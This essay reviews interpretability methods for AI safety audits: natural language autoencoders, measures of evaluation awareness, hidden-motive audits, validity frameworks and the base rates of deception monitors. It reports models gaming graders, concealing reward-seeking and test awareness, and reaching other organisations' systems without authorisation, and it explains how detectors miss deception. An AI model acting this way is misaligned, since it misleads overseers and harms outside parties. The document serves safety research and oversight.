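Recurrence is a form of reliability, but a mistake can also recur, because nearby tokens have similar activations. The rule is useful because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check it against the text. They could not check claims about what the model is planning or believes in this way, and they say that their results on false claims don't extend to these. Such claims matter most for safety. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a larger claim than the tests on passages can support.

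Interventions provide some evidence about the model's internal states. When Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation, changing the rabbit and its rhymes to a mouse and a house. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. This evidence is limited because a vector made from text about mice might promote "mouse" anywhere.

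A second experiment avoids that problem. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when asked for one. When the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered the model at one token of the prompt, using the difference between the original and edited explanations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit contained no odd number to copy, so the explanation had probably captured something about the reward that influenced the model's choice.

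A related tool, the activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Rewording the question changed the scores of the oracles in this study by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The question may suggest such made-up content. For example, "yes" is an easy guess when the question is whether the model thinks the user is Russian, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without a question to suggest it.

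### Labels in developers' own audits

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's pre-release audits have increasingly included readings of the model's internals. The table lists three of these readings and the check that accompanied each.

| What the model did | What the NLA explanations suggested | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian and other languages | The model took the user for a native speaker of that language | Researchers found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies |
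| Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | The model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that | A separate method found a feature for "ends in 91" outweighing one for "ends in 92" |
| Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and added a flag denying it | The model was thinking about a grader and meant the flag to mislead it | The reward experiment on Opus 4.6 described above |

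The first case has the best evidence. The explanations led to a prediction about the training data that the researchers could check and that might have turned out to be false. They also replaced "vodka" in one prompt with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" had not caused the switch.

In the second case, the explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is sensible, but the separate check, an attribution graph, didn't test it. The graph estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. It confirmed where 491 came from, but did not show whether "deception" was the right word for anything in the model.

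The third case, from the Mythos Preview system card, involves the most serious claim, but the evidence for it was checked least directly. The reward experiment used another model in a much simpler situation. It shows that NLAs can detect an unspoken concern with reward, which makes the reading of the macro case more plausible but can't confirm that this model meant this flag to mislead.

### Awareness of being tested

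Developers worry that a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses this example to motivate its approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes that simple steering worked better there than complex methods.

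For the Opus 4.6 audit, the researchers obtained steering vectors by subtracting the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested. The label "evaluation awareness" comes from the design of the prompts rather than from a language model's description. The vector will include anything else that differs between the prompts, so the label's accuracy depends on how closely they match.

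Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used NLAs to measure the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as aware if a grader found a reference to being tested in any of its explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This agreement is about how to read the explanations and doesn't establish that they are right about the model, whose belief nobody can observe directly.

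They checked the measure much as Cronbach and Meehl would have, by predicting how it should behave if it tracked the model's belief that it was being tested. The measure should be higher on tests than in ordinary use, higher when they steered the model towards awareness, and lower when they made a test more realistic. All three predictions held. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Only two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, counted as aware.

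The steering result is the weakest of the three. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the added vector. Devbunova's objection applies to the other two results, since tests differ from ordinary requests in format as well as purpose. One realistic edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound. If the NLA responded partly to exam format, that edit would also lower measured awareness. The grader's instructions reduce this risk, since an explanation that only describes an "Indian chemistry exam format" doesn't count, but rewriting real user requests as exam questions would test it properly.

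The two Claude Code transcripts that counted as aware were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had counted discussion of testing as a belief that a test was under way. Two out of 50 is a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation in which only slightly more than 5% of transcripts count as aware can't be distinguished from ordinary use.

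Misses are a greater concern. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA measure detected such awareness. This is partly because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a long response, but even the explanations for tokens next to an explicit mention showed no sign of awareness. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model believes a situation is real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. It might be useful for this even if it mostly tracked artificial-looking prompts, because developers want to find and rewrite those anyway.

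### Finding a hidden motive

The same study tested NLAs on a full audit. Researchers first trained the target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. One such bias was scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the cause of these behaviours, which meant showing that the model had learned that they exploited known biases of reward models.

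Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to any training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, apparently correctly labelled, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other biases. The agent could see an accurate label for each symptom and still not find the cause. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents, so the failure depends on the SAE's training data as well as on the method.

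The NLA also benefited from knowledge that an ordinary auditor would lack. The researchers trained it just before the model's midpoint, where previous work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and adding the NLA didn't improve the results. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of biased behaviours agents found.

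The successful explanations may not describe the activations at all. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contain the invented study. Given an activation about chocolate in an omelette, it might add "known reward model biases" from those weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that NLA training draws out the model's latent knowledge. This makes little difference to an auditor, because the knowledge is in the model and the explanation leads to it. But someone who cites the same explanation as evidence of what the model was representing while it wrote the recipe needs to rule out that the verbalizer added the content, for example by training a verbalizer from an unmodified Haiku 3.5 and giving it the same activations.

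### Present standing

Interest in these tools is growing partly because developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, and this method is becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards monitoring models and investigating why they misbehave.

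Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The evidence on NLAs fits this assessment. It supports using NLAs more in investigations than in monitoring, where the decision whether to raise an alarm depends on readings that nobody has checked. An investigator who reads that a model took the user for a Russian speaker can test this by changing the prompt or searching the training data before believing it.

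## What evidence a safety claim should show

A developer who reports that a model's "deception" feature stayed inactive during testing wants readers to conclude that the model did not deceive anyone. That conclusion is much stronger than the claim that the feature responds to deceptive text, but the same label can be used for both. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. For component labels, a useful first step is to state which claim the label is meant to support.

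| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to deception | Activity on varied deceptive texts and little on matched honest ones, in stated languages and formats | It is as active on honest discussions of lying |
| The model uses it to deceive | Changing it alters deception more than random controls do, and more than it alters related behaviour | Removing it does as much harm to fiction or persuasion |
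| Watching it will catch deception | Miss and false alarm rates on inputs from real use, and an estimate of how common deception is | A simple classifier does better, or reviewers can't keep up with the alarms |
| If it is inactive, there is no deception | A low miss rate on kinds of deception that nobody used to build or tune the detector, and evidence that the model can't deceive without it | One deceptive case with no activity |

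These claims do not always build on one another. A detector can catch deception by reading a feature that the model never uses, so a developer who claims only to detect deception can leave out ablations. Ablations are relevant if the developer claims that the model does not deceive, because that claim assumes the model can't deceive through another mechanism.

### A declared set of inputs

Even the weakest claim, that a component responds to something, depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, argues that a reading of a neuron counts as a measurement only if it is reported with four things: the population of inputs, the unit, evidence that the numbers come from the model's response, and, for comparisons between training checkpoints, the smallest change it can detect.

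Wilam applies this to OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for computer code, and to the elements of the Python language. To find the neurons that respond to a "for" loop, a program writes three sets of prompts. Set A contains real loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, for instance in a comment or a piece of quoted text. Set C is ordinary code. The program draws everything else, such as variable names, length and nearby code, at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files, and it logs every draw. Each neuron then gets one number:

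profile entry = (mean activation on A − mean activation on B) / σ₀

Here σ₀ is the neuron's usual spread on set C at the same kind of position. If a neuron averages 3.4 on loops and 2.4 on the word "for" elsewhere, and its usual spread is 0.5, its entry is (3.4 − 2.4) / 0.5 = 2. Subtracting the average on set B builds discriminant validity into the score, since a neuron that responds only to the word gets an entry near zero.

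To measure noise, Wilam draws the prompts twice and computes the distance between the two profiles, d = √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is their cosine similarity. If that cosine is 0.98, the noise unit is 0.2. Profiles from two training checkpoints with a cosine of 0.82 are then 0.6 apart, or three noise units. Two of the nine checks determine whether the profile should be read at all. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. The real profile has to exceed the 95th percentile of the results from these meaningless comparisons. The other seven checks only restrict how the profile may be used. In one of them, changing the mix of surrounding code moved profiles by a median of 2.34 noise units, so a profile holds only for the mix on which it was measured.

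The method would be harder to apply to deception. Python's grammar lists every construct, but nobody has a comparable list of ways to deceive, or a collection of texts that shows how often each occurs. Wilam's prompts are also short, with a median of 55 tokens, and the method reads only one position in each. A developer could still declare the inputs, as the method requires, and honest texts about lying would be an obvious counterpart to set B.

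### Auditing a claim about use

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from May 2026, addresses claims that a model uses a component for a particular computation. It sorts existing experiments by the part of a claim they support and introduces no new ones. The sorting uses five kinds of validity, which come mostly from the social sciences.

| Kind of validity | Question about a "deception" feature |
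|---|---|
| Construct | Is "deception" defined well enough for a result to prove the label wrong? |
| Measurement | Does the score repeat on new samples and differ from a random baseline? |
| Internal | Does changing the feature change deception and little else? |
| External | Does this hold for other prompts, other strengths of intervention and other models? |
| Interpretive | Does the name claim more than the evidence supports? |

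A safety claim should establish construct validity first because, as Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* explains, we can't meaningfully test the causal role of something ambiguous. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* gives "deception feature" as an example of a label that implies more than the evidence shows.

Under the framework, researchers should name a measure, a threshold and a dataset before they collect evidence, so that the label can be refuted. For example, they might agree to drop the label if removing the feature lowers the rate of deceptive answers on a particular test by less than a fifth. According to Mechanistic Validity, no published circuit paper is known to have set such a numerical condition in advance.

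To test convergent validity, the framework uses the Jaccard index to compare the components that two methods select. If patching selects 30 heads, an analysis of the weights selects 30, and 20 are in both sets, the index is 20/40, or 0.5, which is just enough to pass. The methods have to rest on different assumptions, so two forms of ablation don't count.

The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention that doesn't account for the overlap expected by chance. Two methods that each picked 80% of a model's heads at random would score about 0.67, while two that each picked 26 heads at random in GPT-2 small, a realistic circuit size, would score only about 0.10. The index also depends on how many components each method selects. In the rankings of Llama 3.1 8B by Opiełka and colleagues, it rises from 0.03 for the top 20 heads to 0.16 for the top 100. Both values are weak under the framework, but 0.03 is about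 two and a half times the chance level and 0.16 is about three times. A paper should therefore report the overlap at several cut-offs, along with the value expected by chance.

The framework also adopts Campbell and Fiske's inequality, but its formula and its explanation differ. For roles i and j and methods a and b, the formula is

r(i by a, i by b) > r(i by a, j by b)

The formula requires two methods' scores for the same role to agree more than one method's scores for one role agree with the other method's scores for a different role. The accompanying text has a stricter requirement, that the two methods' scores for the same role agree more than a single method's scores for different roles. An auditor who applied only the formula would have approved the invented induction and previous-token scores that mostly reflected the method.

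*When Circuits Are Too Broad* makes a narrower proposal, a set of negative controls that it calls mechanistic unit tests. An effect should survive irrelevant rewording of the prompt, disappear on closely matched prompts without the target behaviour, and do little damage to the model's other behaviour. It should also be larger than the effect of simple alternatives given the same budget. Researchers then plot the intended effect against the damage at several strengths of intervention, which would expose a "deception" feature that reduces lying only when it also makes the model incoherent. *Mechanistic Validity* warns against easy comparisons such as arithmetic. Fiction and persuasion would be more informative comparisons for deception.

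Such controls help only if readers know which assumptions a result depends on. Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers that use causal language and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed for its measurements to support its causal claims. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common this omission is in the field.

### Verdict levels

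After an audit, the framework assigns one of five levels, described in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*.

| Level | Main requirement added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined, testable claim and at least one measurement | Descriptions of SAE features without interventions |
| Causally suggestive | Removal has more effect than a random control | The indirect-object circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient and specific | Copy-suppression heads |
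| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree | Induction heads |
| Validated | A complete account within a stated scope | Modular addition in a toy transformer |

Two further verdicts are "underdetermined", for evidence that fits several explanations equally well, and "disconfirmed", for evidence against the claim. The weakest kind of validity sets the level, so excellent ablations can't make up for an unreliable score. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Anatomy* also requires a verdict to name the model, the task and every kind of validity left unaddressed. This stops people from raising the level by citing only favourable results.

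Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* audits the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the circuit alone recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when averages replace everything outside it. Miller and colleagues (2024) got less than 50% with other kinds of ablation. The audit includes a grid for recording how much removing each of three circuits harms each of four tasks, but it can fill in only one of the 12 cells. Its multitrait-multimethod matrix contains a single estimated value, the overlap between patching and weight analysis.

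The framework gives that value as about 0.61 on one page and about 0.67 on another, where the figure is labelled as the framework's own estimate. Other pages are inconsistent about whether "triangulated" ranks above or below "mechanistically supported", whether copy suppression has reached the latter, and whether any published claim is "validated". The audit lists tests of the circuit in other model families as missing, although Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had found the circuit's roles in Pythia models in 2024. A verdict therefore depends on the version of the rules and on what the auditor has read, so a safety claim should set out the evidence instead of citing a level.

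The levels also rank explanations of mechanisms, not the performance of detectors. The probe that recognised the hidden 2024 trigger almost perfectly would count only as "proposed", because its success didn't involve an intervention. The explanation of induction heads has reached "triangulated", but that doesn't make the heads useful for detecting anything dangerous.

### How often an alarm is right

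Someone who wants to use a label in a monitor needs different numbers. Suppose a "deception" detector catches 90% of deceptive cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If one case in 10,000 is deceptive, a million cases divide up as follows:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 10 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are right. On a test set that was half deceptive, 98.9% of the same detector's alarms would be right. A developer therefore can't predict how many alarms will be false in use from the detector's accuracy on such a test set, or from its AUROC, because that number also depends on the base rate, the share of cases that are deceptive.

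The detector may still be useful, because reviewers would read only about 1% of the cases, and deception would be 89 times as common in those as in all cases. A second check that kept 90% of the true alarms and rejected 99% of the false ones would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. This holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both respond to the same misleading cue, such as talk of lying.

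The first detector's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 honest cases, for half of its alarms to be right. A developer would need about 33,000 honest cases with no false alarms to show this with 95% confidence. The measure of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 used 50 ordinary transcripts for comparison, which was enough to compare evaluations but far too few to set an alarm.

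### What the absence of an alarm shows

Now suppose the detector misses 30% of deceptive cases on unfamiliar inputs instead of 10%. The features Karne tested did worse, missing 35% of Cyrillic Serbian sentences at the deepest layer. In a million unfamiliar cases at the same base rate, the detector would now miss 30 deceptive ones. The chance that a case without an alarm is deceptive would rise from about one in 99,000 to one in 33,000. Both chances are small mainly because deception was assumed to be rare, at one in 10,000 cases before anyone ran the detector.

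An auditor can't assume that deception is rare when the question is whether a new model deceives people at all. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and gives it a test in which a deceptive model would certainly deceive. If the test raises no alarm, the auditor's estimate falls to 1.1% with a 10% miss rate, but only to 3.3% with a 30% miss rate.

More tests help if the detector's misses are independent. In that case, a second test without an alarm would lower the estimate to about 1%. But the detector may have missed the deception because the feature doesn't respond to deception in that language, or because another feature represents it there. It would then miss the next case for the same reason, and the estimate would still be about 3% after a hundred tests without an alarm.

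A claim of absence is the hardest of the four to support because it depends on the detector's miss rate for kinds of deception that nobody has thought of, and a developer can't collect examples of those. The best substitute is to leave whole kinds of deception out when building the detector, then measure how many cases of each it misses. That gives evidence about new kinds only if they resemble the ones left out.

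A safety claim can fail before any detector runs if the search leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened in a recent search by Anthropic. In July 2026, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and reported three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August and found a fourth incident.

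Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, a far lower base rate than in the worked example.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but small positive control. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding every one would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 60%. They were also similar, since all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. The result is good evidence that similar incidents are not common in those transcripts, but weaker evidence about incidents that leave different traces.

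### An outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a claim of absence about whole models. It argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, partly because the company's alignment assessment didn't find any. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, which could hide such misalignment from the assessment, may be more common than Anthropic believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

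METR, which independently evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) accept as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

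The reviewers thus accepted the conclusion without accepting the claim of absence. If a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion holds even if every detector of bad intentions fails. But that argument weakens as models become more capable, and the conclusion then depends more on the detectors. METR (2026) had raised a related problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed with the report about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment.

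Outside review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not rerun the tests. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. However, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they can't examine the data.

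### Cost, thresholds and useful tools

One objection to these standards is that full validation takes too much work. The grid for the indirect-object circuit has 11 empty cells for one task in a small model, and an SAE may have millions of features. Software is making the routine checks easier, which partly answers the objection. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a library that runs six diagnostics on a circuit with a single command and lets researchers search for the same circuit by several methods. They note that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, so running only one check to save work can produce the wrong answer.

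Software doesn't remove the largest part of the work, which is collecting realistic examples of the behaviour, including rare and unfamiliar kinds. But only labels used in safety claims need these tests. A researcher browsing features for ideas can rely on automatic descriptions, while a company that tells regulators its model doesn't deceive people should run the tests.

Critics can also fairly object that the thresholds are arbitrary. Mechanistic Validity requires a copying score above 0.5 for a name-mover head and fails a head below 0.3, so a head at 0.4 gets no clear verdict. Wilam's noise units give thresholds a more natural scale, but requiring a difference of three units is still a choice. Fixing the threshold in advance at least prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their results, and publishing the raw score lets others apply their own thresholds.

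Thresholds are easier to justify for detectors, because they can be based on the consequences of errors. If a team can review 1,000 alarms for every million cases, the false alarm rate has to stay below about 0.1%. The tolerable miss rate depends on how much harm one missed case could do. There is no similar way to calculate how much overlap between two methods is enough to call a head a "name-mover".

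The strongest objection is that a tool can be useful before researchers agree on how to define what it measures. Doctors used thermometers long before physicists had a good theory of heat, and a feature that catches fraud is valuable even if nobody can define deception. Mechanistic Validity partly accepts this, saying of knowledge neurons and ROME that "a tool can work for the wrong reasons". Measured error rates are enough to support a claim that a feature catches known kinds of fraud.

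Error rates hold only for inputs like those they were measured on. A developer who expects the feature to work on a new kind of fraud needs evidence that it tracks deception itself. Without that evidence, the developer can still use the feature under a neutral name, such as "fraud alarm 17", and publish its error rates with a list of the kinds of fraud tested.
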